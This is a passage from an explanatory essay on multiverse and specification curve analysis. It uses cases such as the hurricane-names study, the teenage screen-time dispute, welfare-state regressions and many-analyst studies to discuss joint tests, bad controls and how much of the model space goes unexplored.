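The plot has two panels. The upper one shows the estimates as dots, ordered from smallest to largest. The lower one has a row for each option, with a mark under every estimate that used it. The toy forecasts would form three groups, with four dots near 168, four between 272 and 280, and four between 717 and 824. The marks for each functional form would fall under a single group, while the marks for data and fitting method would be spread across all three. A reader could therefore see that the forecast depends mainly on functional form.

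The main example in "Specification curve analysis" is a 2014 study reporting that hurricanes with feminine names cause more deaths, supposedly because people find them less threatening and take fewer precautions. The journal then published four letters disputing how the study handled the deadliest storms and property damage. The hurricane researchers had decided to exclude Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416 deaths) as outliers after running the analysis with both storms included.

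Simonsohn and colleagues considered five decisions: which storms to include, how to measure the femininity of a name, which type of regression to run, whether the effect of the name should depend on the storm's severity, and what to control for. They arrived at 1,728 reasonable specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from about one fewer death to 12 more, with a median of 1.63 more. The estimate was positive in 1,704 specifications but statistically significant in only 37.

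These numbers make the dispute easier to assess. Only 37 specifications produce a significant effect, and nearly 1,700 do not. Readers don't have to decide whether the critics were right about outliers and damage, because even with the original study's choices on both, changing almost any other arbitrary choice makes the result non-significant.

### Testing all the specifications together

Thirty-seven of the 1,728 specifications gave significant results. If each specification had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, about 86 would be significant by chance. But the specifications use nearly the same storms and share most of their choices, so they tend to be right or wrong together, and no simple formula gives the number to expect.

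Simonsohn and colleagues use *resampling*, shuffling the names among the hurricanes at random. A shuffled data set keeps the real deaths, damage and dates, but any link between a storm's name and its deaths is due to chance. They run all 1,728 specifications on it, shuffle again, and repeat this 500 times. Because each shuffled data set goes through every specification, the results are correlated in much the same way as the real ones. The shuffled names produced at least as many significant results as the real names, which produced 37, in 425 of the 500 data sets, so the p-value for the whole set of specifications is 425/500 = 0.85.

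The analyst has to reduce a curve to a single number to compare it with the shuffled ones. The 2015 paper uses three such numbers: the median estimate, the share of estimates with the more common sign, and the share that have that sign and are significant. It applies them to the hurricane data and to two findings from a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs, some under distinctively Black names. The CV analysis has 90 specifications, which combine two types of regression, three samples (men, women or both) and 15 measures of CV quality.

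| Finding | Median estimate | Expected sign | Expected sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names cause more deaths | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) |
| Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 percentage points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
| Black names benefit less from a better CV | 2.0 percentage points less (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

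The callback finding holds up very well, but it would have failed a rule like Leamer's because five of the 90 specifications were not significant. The result for CV quality is harder to judge, because one statistic is significant and the other two are not, and the choice of statistic is itself a fork. According to *Post-Selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)* (Girardi, Vesely and colleagues, 2024), the 2020 version of the method uses the median, a count of significant results, and Stouffer's method, which combines the p-values of all the specifications into one score.

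Shuffling makes sense when values were assigned at random, as the names on the CVs were. It is less convincing for the hurricanes. Simonsohn and colleagues note in their supplement that all hurricane names were of one gender before 1979, so a storm's name depended partly on its year. Girardi and colleagues argue that simple shuffling is valid only if the shuffled variable is unrelated to the other predictors, which is rarely true outside balanced experiments.

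When the data don't come from a randomised experiment, the usual alternative is a *bootstrap*, which creates new data sets by drawing rows from the real one with replacement. *Tone in politics is not systematically related to macro trends* (2024) describes the steps. The analysts first estimate the effect in each specification and subtract it from the outcome, so that the effect becomes zero in every specification. For example, if a specification estimates that one more unit of x adds 3 to y, a person with x = 2 and y = 10 gets an adjusted y of 4. The analysts then draw rows at random, using the same rows for all specifications, and rerun every specification. After 500 rounds, they calculate how often the resampled data gave at least as many significant results as the real data.

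Resampling can correct for flawed specifications. In a simulation with no true effect, Simonsohn and colleagues used a type of regression unsuited to count data. Each of five specifications gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. The false-positive rate of the joint tests stayed at 5% or just above.

Girardi and colleagues found a problem with the bootstrap when the outcome is yes or no. Regressions for such outcomes use the logarithm of the odds, which is minus infinity for a "no" and plus infinity for a "yes". The step meant to remove the effect subtracts a finite number, which leaves these values infinite and so changes no outcomes. Girardi and colleagues report that the test controls false positives poorly in such cases, and advise against using it there.

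### Why the share of agreeing specifications isn't a probability

In the hurricane study, 98.6% of the specifications gave more deaths for feminine names, but the p-value of 0.156 means that roughly one shuffled data set in six was at least as one-sided, in one direction or the other. The 98.6% is therefore not the probability that the claim is true. The CVs are an even clearer example, because all 90 specifications agreed on the sign and the p-value was still 0.125. No data set can be more one-sided than 90 out of 90, and the test counts ties as half, so about a quarter of the shuffled data sets must have been unanimous too.

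The specifications agree so often because they share data. Running 1,728 analyses on fewer than a hundred hurricanes doesn't increase the sample size, and if the storms with feminine names happened to be deadlier by chance, nearly every specification would reflect that.

Researchers sometimes overlook this correlation. *Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis* (2026) ran 576 specifications per effect on measurements of brain waves. It used a binomial test, which treats specifications as independent, to judge whether more than 5% of a subset was significant. For subsets of 288, the threshold was about 7.6%. Suppose such a subset consisted of six independent analyses, each in 48 nearly identical versions. One false positive among the six would make 48 of the 288 specifications significant, or 17%. If there were no real effect, at least one of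 the six would give a false positive 26% of the time, so the threshold would be far too low.

Even without this correlation, the share would depend on how the analyst divided up the options. In the toy multiverse, 8 of the 12 forecasts (67%) are below 300. If the analyst adds S-curves with ceilings of 100 and 300, the share rises to 16 of 20 (80%). If the analyst uses only the ceiling of 200, the share falls to 50%. The six measurements and the evidence against the exponential are the same in all three cases. The share changes because each ceiling the analyst includes adds four forecasts below 300.

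To turn the share into a probability, the analyst would need to weight each specification by its plausibility. Counting them equally means assuming they are equally plausible, which hardly anyone believes. Steegen et al. say that some options may well be better than others, but still want all the plausible ones in the multiverse. Hall, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Tasks and Visualizations in Multiverse Analysis Reports*, warn of "illusions of probability" when a plot shows how often each result occurs. A histogram of specifications looks like a histogram of random draws, so readers can easily mistake one for the other. *Milliways* (2024), which describes a program for exploring multiverses, calls the uncertainty in an estimate *probabilistic* and the uncertainty that comes from analysts' choices *possibilistic*.

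Specifications can be weighted by how often analysts choose them. When many teams independently analyse the same data, popular choices appear more often, and *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (2024) describes such a study as a multiverse weighted by popularity. This is better than equal weighting if analysts tend to choose well, but a method can also be popular because it is the default in the software.

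Steegen et al. suggest averaging the p-values as a first attempt at a summary. If all the options seem plausible, they say, the average is like the p-value of a preregistered study whose options were picked at random. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* advises against pooling p-values in this way. One difficulty is that the false positive rate depends on how closely the p-values are related. If there is no effect and two specifications always give the same p-value, their average falls below 0.05 in 5% of studies, as it should. If the two p-values are independent, it does so in only 0.5%. A real multiverse is somewhere in between.

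Counting significant results can also mislead because some options, such as excluding women who were unsure of their dates, shrink the sample, which makes a real effect harder to detect. A specification can therefore be non-significant even though its estimate is about the same as the others. For example, the 42% of specifications that were significant for religiosity in the second fertility study would not be strong evidence against an effect if the study were so small that it would detect a real one only 40% of the time. A specification curve avoids part of this problem by plotting the estimates themselves.

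### What does the joint test reject?

The joint test also has a problem of interpretation. Let β₁, β₂, … β_K be the effects in the K specifications. The null hypothesis is that all of them are zero:

H: β₁ = β₂ = … = β_K = 0.

If the test rejects H, at least one of the effects is not zero. Readers usually want to know other things, such as whether the effect exists in the specifications they trust or how large it is.

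The difference matters when one specification is flawed. Suppose a drug does nothing, but older people are more likely both to take it and to fall ill. Eleven specifications adjust for age and one does not. The drug's effect is zero in the eleven and positive in the twelfth, because the twelfth also picks up the effect of age. H is then false, and with enough data the joint test will almost certainly reject it. That rejection is correct, but a reader who takes it as evidence that the drug is harmful will be wrong.

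Defenders of the joint test can reply that the twelfth specification should never have been on the list, because Simonsohn and colleagues include only specifications they expect to be valid. If every specification is a valid test of the same effect, then either all the effects are zero or none is, and rejecting H supports the conclusion readers want. I think this reply works in principle, but it makes the meaning of the test depend on whether every specification on the list is valid.

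Similarly, Rubin argues that researchers running multiple tests often correct their p-values to protect a claim that at least one of the effects exists, though sometimes they never make that claim. A joint test of all specifications doesn't directly answer a researcher's question about one particular specification.

The joint test is of little use for forecasts. Nobody doubts that the toy quantity grew, so there is no point in testing the hypothesis of no effect. The analyst wants to know which of 12 forecasts to believe, and shuffling the measurements would not help with that. A multiverse of forecasts can still show how much they differ and which analysis choice causes the difference.

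### Asking which specifications show an effect

Girardi and colleagues designed PIMA (post-selection inference in multiverse analysis) to find out more than whether at least one effect exists. The simplest way to do this would be a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 1,728 specifications, a result would need a p-value below about 0.00003. This threshold is far too strict when the specifications are strongly correlated, and would miss most real effects.

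PIMA relies on flipping signs. In the simplest case, an ordinary linear regression, it works like this:

1. For each person, work out how far x and y are from the values that the control variables predict, and multiply the two differences. A positive product means that x and y deviate in the same direction.
2. Add up the products to get a score. If x has no effect, positive and negative products should roughly cancel out.
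3. Flip the sign of each product at random and add them up again. Repeat this many times to see what scores chance alone produces.

Suppose that four people have products of 3, 1, 2 and −1, so the score is 5. There are 16 ways to assign the signs, and six of them give a score of at least 5 or at most −5. The p-value is therefore 6/16, or 0.375. (The full method also rescales the scores, which this example leaves out.)

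In a multiverse, PIMA flips the same people's signs in every specification, which preserves the correlations between specifications. It then combines the scores, for example by taking their average or the largest one. As in the joint test, it compares the actual combined score with those obtained after flipping to get a p-value for H.

Researchers can also use the largest score to test individual specifications. PIMA compares each specification's real score with the largest score from any specification in each round of flips. A specification passes if its score is higher than the largest score that chance would usually produce across the whole set. Researchers can therefore look at all the results, pick the specification they prefer and still report a valid p-value for it. PIMA can also give a lower limit on the proportion of specifications with a real effect, which is sometimes more informative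 than the individual p-values.

The original version assumes that observations are independent. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (Vesely and Andreella, 2026) extends it to clustered data, such as repeated measurements of the same people. Standard models for such data require an assumption about how the effect varies between clusters, and a wrong assumption can cause false positives. PIMAX avoids much of this problem by summarising each cluster in a single number and then flipping signs cluster by cluster.

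These methods identify which specifications show an effect, but that effect is not always the one readers care about. In the drug example, PIMA could correctly single out the analysis that ignores age, but researchers would still need to know about the role of age to see why that analysis is misleading. The lower limit on the proportion also depends on the list of specifications, just as the share of agreeing forecasts did. Girardi and colleagues state that PIMA is valid only if all the specifications are reasonable and the researchers chose them before the analysis.

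## Who decides which specifications count?

A multiverse analysis replaces a single analysis with a list of reasonable specifications, but the analyst still chooses which decisions to vary and which options to allow for each. Readers see results only from the specifications on that list. Hullman, in *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, sees no reason to expect researchers to agree on a multiverse more easily than on one analysis.

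Mistakes in the list of options multiply across forks. Suppose a multiverse has five forks with two options each, and only one option at each fork is sound. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Guide to the Multiverse*, point out that only one specification in 32, or 3%, is then sound throughout. With three options per fork, it is one in 243. We can learn very little about the effect from the median of such a set, though the number of specifications makes the analysis look thorough.

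### Equivalent, inferior or uncertain options

Del Giudice and Gangestad propose sorting the decisions before running any analyses. They illustrate this with an invented study of whether inflammation causes depression, in which researchers measure inflammation with four blood markers.

A decision is *equivalent* when every option measures the same thing, estimates the same effect and is about equally precise. For example, an analyst excluding extreme blood readings could drop values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, drop those more than 3.5 away, or use a rule based on quartiles. Each rule leaves between 283 and 289 people in the sample, and there is no reason to prefer one, so all three belong in the multiverse.

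Other decisions are *non-equivalent*, because the analyst has good reason to think one option is better. For example, combining several blood markers of inflammation cancels out some of their noise. If four markers each correlate at 0.60 with the true level of inflammation, their sum correlates at 0.83. A single marker will predictably give a weaker estimate, so adding it to the multiverse makes the effect look fragile when only the measurement is poor. Options can also differ in precision. In one study of social status and generosity, the sample ranged from 114 to 300 participants depending on the exclusion rules.

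A decision is *uncertain* if the options probably give different answers and nobody knows which is right. In the invented study, the decision whether to adjust for fatigue is uncertain. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend running a separate multiverse for each option rather than pooling the options.

### How a bad control spreads the estimates

Adjusting for a variable means, roughly, comparing people who have the same value of it. Whether that helps depends on what causes what. Inflammation may affect depression directly, but there are two possible diagrams for fatigue:

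- **Fatigue as a common effect:** inflammation → fatigue ← depression
- **Fatigue as an intermediate step:** inflammation → fatigue → depression

If inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, adjusting for fatigue creates a false association between them. Among equally tired people, those with little inflammation must be tired for some other reason, and depression is a likely one. Low inflammation will therefore go with more depression, even if inflammation makes depression worse. Statisticians call a common effect like fatigue a *collider*.

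A small calculation shows how much damage this can do. Put all three variables on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that one unit of inflammation raises depression by 0.20, and that fatigue equals 0.3 times inflammation plus 0.6 times depression plus noise. Fatigue then has a correlation of 0.42 with inflammation and 0.66 with depression. Without adjusting for fatigue, the analyst gets the correct effect, 0.20. With the adjustment, the estimate is

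(0.20 − 0.42 × 0.66) / (1 − 0.42²) = −0.09.

If the analyst treats fatigue as an optional control, half the specifications will give about 0.20 and half about −0.09. The finding looks fragile only because the half that control for fatigue are wrong, and a larger sample would not make the two sets of estimates agree. Picking the models that fit best would select the wrong ones, because the model with fatigue explains 44% of the variation in depression and the correct model explains only 4%.

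If fatigue is instead an intermediate step, both kinds of specification are legitimate, but they estimate different effects. Leaving fatigue out gives the total effect of inflammation, and including it gives only the part that doesn't pass through fatigue. Both diagrams allow the same correlations, so the analyst can't choose between them by checking which fits the data better.

Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated 300 people with a true direct effect of 0.20 and fatigue as a common effect. They ran every combination of 19 ways to use the blood markers, 16 sets of controls and four treatments of extreme values. The median of the 1,216 estimates was 0.01, and the significant estimates were a mix of positive and negative. Their sorting then left two sets of six specifications. The six without fatigue all gave significant estimates between 0.14 and 0.16, slightly below the true effect because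 the blood markers are imperfect. The six with fatigue gave estimates between −0.04 and 0.01.

They knew which set was right because they had generated the data. A researcher with real data would see two tight clusters and need outside evidence to choose between them. But they could at least see that the disagreement was about fatigue, which is hard to see from a median of 0.01.

### Teenagers and screens

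In 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published a specification curve analysis of whether teenagers who use more digital technology have lower well-being, using surveys of 355,358 teenagers in the United States and Britain. The main choices were which questions to use for well-being, which to use for technology, and whether to add a fixed set of controls. These choices gave 372 specifications for one American survey, 40,966 for another, and 603,979,752 for the British Millennium Cohort Study. Orben and Przybylski ran 20,004 of the specifications for the British study.

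Orben and Przybylski reported each result as a standardised coefficient, β, the number of standard deviations by which well-being differs when technology use is one standard deviation higher. The median coefficients for the three surveys were −0.035, −0.005 and −0.032. They concluded that the association was negative but probably too small to justify changing policy. In the British survey, wearing glasses had a more negative association with well-being than technology use did.

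In 2022, Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues ran specification curves on the same surveys. They reproduced the original results with the original settings, then looked at social media separately from other screen activities and at girls separately from boys. They also removed controls that might be intermediate steps and gave each well-being scale equal weight. Among girls, the median β for social media ranged from −0.11 to −0.24, which they called a substantial association. In *Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic* (2023), published in his newsletter After Babel, Haidt says that Orben and Przybylski made six choices, "each one defensible", that together hid a larger association.

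Orben, in *Improving Transparency*, a thesis chapter based on the 2019 study, breaks down the British results by fork:

| Specifications included | Median β |
|---|---|
| All | −0.032 |
| Social media only | −0.056 |
| Weekday television only | −0.043 |
| Electronic games only | 0.013 |
| Owning a computer only | −0.003 |
| Well-being reported by teenagers | −0.046 |
| Well-being reported by caregivers | about 0 |
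| Without controls | −0.068 |
| With controls | −0.005 |

Much of the dispute is about which association to estimate. In *But aren't the links between social media use and depression small?*, Twenge objects that the 2019 study counted watching television, talking on the phone and even owning a computer as screen time. The average association can be small for all technology and all teenagers but larger for girls on social media. When researchers ask more similar questions, their answers are closer. Haidt notes that Orben's own 2020 review put the correlation between social media use and well-being at −0.10 to −0.15 for boys and girls together.

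The weighting of the specifications also matters. The British survey had 24 well-being questions for teenagers and 25 for caregivers, and Orben and Przybylski allowed any combination within each group. Each additional question doubles the number of combinations, so caregivers' answers account for two-thirds of the 604 million specifications, although one extra question is no reason to give them twice the weight. In the sample of specifications they ran, the split was about even. The median depends on this split because teenagers' reports show an association and caregivers' reports show almost none.

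Another criticism, from Del Giudice and Gangestad, is that the multiverse includes more than 15,000 measures made from four or fewer of the caregivers' questions, but these can hardly have changed the median. A single question has an estimated reliability of only 0.14, meaning that 86% of the variation in the answers is noise, compared with about 0.80 for the full questionnaire. However, the 25 questions have over 33 million combinations, and a typical one contains 12 or 13 questions and has a reliability of about 0.66 by the standard formula.

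The choice of controls is harder to resolve. In the British survey, adding controls, including closeness to parents and negative attitudes towards school, moves the median β from −0.068 to −0.005. If social media turns teenagers against school and this makes them unhappy, adjusting for attitudes towards school removes part of the effect. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* raises this objection. But if teenagers who already dislike school are both unhappier and more often online, leaving the control out makes social media look more harmful than it is. *Social media and youth mental health* (2024) uses simulations and specification curves to warn about ignoring such influences. On Del Giudice and Gangestad's scheme, whether to include the control is an uncertain decision, and running more specifications won't settle it. Orben and Przybylski also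 dropped anyone with a missing answer, which reduced the median sample from 11,018 without controls to 6,566 with them, so some of the change in β may be due to the change in sample.

Neither multiverse tests what Haidt considers the most important effect. He argues that social media changed social life for a whole generation, including teenagers who don't use it. A girl who quit in 2015 might have felt worse because all her friends were still online. Comparing heavy users with light users at one point in time can't measure this effect, whatever the controls.

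### Billions of regressions

The other dispute is about political science. In *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) calculated more than 3.6 billion estimates on four topics. The largest analysis covered the generosity of welfare states in 33 countries, with 18 possible influences such as the strength of trade unions. They tried each of the 262,143 possible combinations of these influences with seven groups of countries, three periods, six measures of generosity, four ways of allowing for fixed differences between countries and years, and three ways of calculating standard errors, for a total of 396,360,216 regressions.

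For most of the influences, between 20% and 40% of the estimates were significant at p < 0.1. Nearly all had many significant estimates in both directions. Ganslmeier and Vlandas say in the Social Policy Association's *Taking stock of welfare state determinants* that these contradictory results came from reasonable and widely used choices. Results for trust in institutions, one of the other topics, were more stable. Across all four topics, changing the sample or the outcome measure affected the results more than changing the controls did.

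The sociologist Katrin Auspurg replied in a letter that a few well-considered models are a better test of robustness. According to LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), she argues that mechanically combining modelling choices and selecting models by fit greatly exaggerates the uncertainty. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman report in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that once Auspurg chose a clear estimand in her reanalysis, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variation.

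Suppose that strong unions help left-wing parties win power, and that those parties then expand the welfare state. To estimate the effect of party power, an analyst should adjust for union strength, which influences both party power and the welfare state. To estimate the full effect of unions, the analyst should not adjust for party power, because part of that effect passes through it. A regression containing both variables can therefore estimate the effect of party power but not the full effect of unions. Ganslmeier and Vlandas collected an estimate for every influence in every regression, so their set of estimates mixes direct and total effects.

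They did check whether bad models were responsible, by removing regressions in which the influence of interest was strongly correlated with a control and, separately, by keeping only the best-fitting 10%. The results hardly changed. But as the fatigue example shows, a good fit doesn't mean a model estimates the right quantity.

Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, answer that researchers disagree about which models are justified. For example, some would test a theory about unions on all wealthy countries and others only on Western Europe. Researchers who study democracy use several indices that often differ. Ganslmeier and Vlandas argue that narrowing the list of models first may assume away the uncertainty the analysis is supposed to measure. They add that even in Auspurg's restricted set, more than 65% of the estimates of the link between union membership and social spending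 were not significant.

That figure shows that the association is not robustly significant, but it doesn't support the more alarming finding that significant results point both ways, because an insignificant estimate can still be positive. If nearly all the estimates in the restricted set were positive, the data would suggest a weak or imprecisely measured association. If many were clearly negative, reasonable models would conflict. The reply reports how many estimates are insignificant, but not how many have reversed signs.

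Auspurg's objection about controls can't explain all the differences in results, since the controls mattered least. But the choice of sample, like the choice of controls, can change the estimand. If unions raise spending in one group of countries and not in another, estimates for the two groups should differ, and both can be right. Different results across samples are evidence of instability only if the estimates were supposed to measure the same thing.

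### What is the multiverse for?

Rohrer and colleagues argue that what belongs in a multiverse depends on whether its purpose is critique, persuasion or inference. Gelman helped to introduce the method in 2016 mainly for critique. A critic wants to know what the researchers might have done differently, so the multiverse should contain the choices they would plausibly have made, even some that change the estimand. Steegen et al. could therefore take their definitions of fertile days from the original researchers' other papers. This works well for showing how easily the published result could have been different, though it would be a strange way to find the best estimate of how fertility affects voting.

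In a 2017 study of whether birth order affects personality, Rohrer used a specification curve to persuade readers. For almost all the traits, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference. The argument is that readers need not agree on which analysis is best if all the analyses lead to the same conclusion. This argument can persuade only readers who accept the list of specifications. Twenge and colleagues did not accept Orben and Przybylski's list, so its thousands of specifications did not persuade them.

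Using multiverses to persuade also brings back selective reporting. Rohrer and colleagues warn that researchers may leave out multiverses that don't support their conclusion well enough, as they can with ordinary robustness checks. For example, an analyst of the toy growth data could run the multiverse with and without S-curves, then publish only the version without them, in which the forecasts agree. Readers could not know that the other version existed.

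The strictest requirement applies to inference, where every specification must target the same estimand. Otherwise the spread of results partly reflects uncertainty about which question is being asked. Researchers often don't know enough about the causes involved to say which controls meet this requirement. Rohrer and colleagues suspect that the method appeals partly because it seems to avoid causal assumptions. They also doubt that Del Giudice and Gangestad's sorting removes the problem, because two experts can classify the same decision differently. Without preregistration, researchers could even call options equivalent because the results suit them.

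Whether a specification targets the estimand is still a useful test for including it, because the analyst must give a reason that others can dispute. The 12 toy forecasts pass this test because they all predict the same quantity. The fitting methods are nearly equivalent, but the choice of curve is uncertain, so the analyst should report the forecasts for each curve separately.

### Too narrow or too wide?

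A list of specifications that is too narrow makes a result look more robust than it is, as the four exponential forecasts do, while one that is too wide makes it look more fragile than it is, as the 1,216 specifications did for inflammation. An analyst can't tell which mistake has happened from the spread of the results alone, because a narrow spread may come from a solid finding or a short list, and a wide one from real uncertainty or a bad control.

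One useful kind of evidence is how much of the disagreement between specifications is due to chance. Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, treats each robustness check as a regression that may be biased, and proposes a "robustness radius" to measure how far the checks' estimands are from the main one. The measure accounts for sampling error and for the correlation between regressions. To see why the correlation matters, suppose two specifications give 0.20 and 0.12, each with a standard error of 0.03. If they came from separate samples, the difference would be less than two standard errors and might well be chance. If they share most of their data and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.013. The difference is then about six standard errors, so the two specifications are almost certainly estimating different quantities.

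A large gap doesn't show which specification is right, or whether either should be dropped. To decide that, the analyst needs to find the choice that caused the gap and look for evidence about it from outside the results. If the choice is between measures, the analyst can check how well each one agrees with other measures of the same thing. Del Giudice and Gangestad questioned their fourth blood marker because it had almost no correlation with the other three, without looking at its relationship to depression. If the choice is whether to include a control, evidence about timing or an experiment may show whether the control is a cause or a consequence. An experiment that made people less tired but left them just as depressed would count against the diagram in which fatigue causes depression. The analyst can also simulate data with a known effect and see which specifications recover it, although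 the simulation has to assume a causal diagram.

Where no such evidence exists, a list of specifications that is too wide does less harm than one that is too narrow, provided the analyst shows the results for each analytic choice. Readers who think fatigue is a bad control can ignore the specifications that include it, but if they think an option is missing, they have to run it themselves. Twenge and colleagues could do this because they had access to the same surveys, and they reproduced the original numbers before changing anything.

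## How much of the model space do studies leave unexplored?

Few readers reanalyse a study as Twenge and colleagues did, so most depend on the specifications the researchers ran, which are usually a tiny part of the model space. For example, ten analytic decisions with three options each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 specifications. A paper with one main analysis and three robustness checks covers four of them, or 0.007%.

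The checks also tend to be close to the main analysis, because researchers usually change one choice at a time. Only 20 of the 59,049 specifications differ from the main one in a single choice, while 92% differ in five or more.

Computers can search much more widely. Muñoz and Young (2018), in *We Ran 9 Billion Regressions*, argue that published estimates reveal only a small fraction of the possible results. *The Many Worlds of Analysis*, a textbook chapter, calls their multiverse analysis the most ambitious on record and says that an ordinary computer can run about 100,000 specifications an hour. At that rate, nine billion would take about ten years, yet a study with just 21 forks of three options each has more than ten billion specifications.

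### Why the fraction explored is a poor guide

The 12 toy forecasts show why counting specifications is a poor way to measure how much of the model space a study explores. The four exponential specifications make up a third of the multiverse, but their forecasts only run from 717 to 824. Running one specification for each curve, with all six values and the best line, covers only a quarter of the multiverse but gives forecasts of 168, 280 and 824, almost the full range. The fraction covered also depends on how many ceilings the analyst lists for the S-curve, as the share of agreeing forecasts did, even though ceilings between 200 and 400 only add forecasts between the existing ones.

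How researchers choose their specifications matters more than what fraction they run. Suppose 5% of the specifications contradict a paper's conclusion. A random sample of four would include none of them 81% of the time, since 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. With a sample of 59, that chance falls below 5%. These figures hold whether the model space contains 59,049 specifications or nine billion, so a random sample can be informative even if it covers almost none of the space.

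Random checks are especially good at exposing fragile results. A Research Outreach article on Young's work describes "knife edge" results that hold in only one of 100 plausible models. Three random checks would all support such a result about one time in a million. But researchers choose their own robustness checks, often after seeing the results, so three supportive checks in a paper are much weaker evidence than three random ones.

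### What other analysts would have done

A random sample still has to come from someone's list of options. In a *many-analyst study*, the organisers avoid writing that list by giving many teams the same data and question and letting each choose its own analysis. The teams' choices are a sample of what competent people would try. According to *The Many Worlds of Analysis*, participants almost always underestimate the range of models that other teams will use.

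*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the referees they had met during their careers. Two people rated skin tone from photographs, which were available for 1,586 players. The teams commented on one another's methods before submitting their final results.

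The results were odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The median of 1.31 means the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect, nine found no significant effect, and none found a significant negative one. The range overstates the disagreement, because 20 of the 29 estimates were between 1.18 and 1.48. The highest estimate, 2.93, had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so it was compatible with a large effect in either direction or no effect at all.

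In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published a larger experiment on brain imaging. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, 70 teams analysed scans of 108 people making risky decisions. The teams answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region was active. *The Failure of Blobology* reports that the share of teams answering yes ranged from 5.7% to 84.3% depending on the question. Two teams picked at random would disagree 11% of the time on a question with 5.7% yes answers, and 47% of the time on one with 37.1%.

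The most detailed record of analysts' choices comes from Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams used an international survey covering 31 countries, with up to five waves between 1985 and 2016. The teams submitted their plans before running the models, and the organisers checked their code.

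The 72 teams submitted 1,261 models, of which 1,253 produced an estimate. A little over half of the estimates were not significant, about a quarter were significantly negative, and 16.9% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, making 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and concluded in 12 that the data could not test it.

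Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the differences. They coded 166 decisions, including a few characteristics of the teams, such as the software they used. More than 95% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained. Knowing a team's coded decisions therefore barely helps to predict its estimate, but this does not mean that 95% of the model space is unexplored. Decisions predicted estimates better in a multiverse of 2,304 models that the organisers built themselves, where 23 decisions explained about 16% of the variation, compared with 2.6% for the decisions of the real teams.

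### Estimating the unseen share

A sample of analysts can also help to estimate what the sample missed. Biologists have a similar problem when they catch 100 butterflies and want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the species that appear exactly once. If N is the number of observations and n₁ is the number of types seen once, then

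unseen share ≈ n₁/N.

If 15 of the 100 butterflies caught are each the only one of their species in the sample, the next butterfly has about a 15% chance of being a species not yet caught. If you set aside each of the 100 butterflies in turn, the other 99 won't include its species in 15 cases, so 15% is a reasonable guess for the next catch.

For data analysis, the estimate is the chance that the next analyst will do something nobody in the sample did. This differs from the fraction of all possible specifications that remain untried, because specifications that no analyst would ever choose don't count toward the estimate.

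Breznau and colleagues found that no two of the 1,261 models were identical, so n₁ and N are both 1,261 and the estimated unseen share is 100%. This estimate is a new calculation from their counts, as are the others below. It needs some caution because the teams submitted an average of 17.5 models each, and a team is unlikely to submit the same model twice. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* leaves this study out of its comparison because it is unclear which of a team's several estimates to use. But counting teams instead of models also gives 100%, because no two teams made the same set of major decisions.

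When the estimate is 100%, the number of possible workflows could still be anywhere from hundreds to billions. If there were only 900, all equally popular, 72 teams choosing at random would still all pick different ones about 5% of the time. The unseen share would be large even in this case, at 92%, because the teams would have used only 72 of the 900 workflows.

The estimate also depends on how finely we describe an analysis. In the football study, all 29 specifications were different, but 14 teams used the same set of control variables as at least one other team, while 15 used a set that no other team used. Counted individually, control variables were included 81 times across all the teams, and only three variables appeared just once.

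| What counts as a type | Observations | Seen once | Estimated unseen share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, immigration study | 1,261 | 1,261 | 100% |
| Full specification, football study | 29 | 29 | 100% |
| Set of control variables, football study | 29 | 15 | 52% |
| Single control variable, football study | 81 | 3 | 4% |
| Conclusion, football study | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Conclusion, immigration study | 89 | 0 | 0% |

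The immigration study probably has the same pattern for single decisions, though the published counts give only a rough upper limit on the unseen share. Teams made 107 of the 166 decisions at least three times each, and only one or two teams made each of the other 59. If all 59 appeared once and the rest exactly three times, the unseen share would be 59/380, or about 16%. The true figure is probably much lower, because many of the common decisions must have appeared far more often. So almost every new analysis combines mostly familiar choices in a new way.

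Good–Turing assumes that analysts choose independently, which is not quite true. In *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a many-analyst study in epidemiology, the only two analysts who used a particular type of regression worked at the same institute. Shared habits like this create repeats in the sample, which lower n₁ and make the unseen share look smaller than it is.

### New specifications, familiar conclusions

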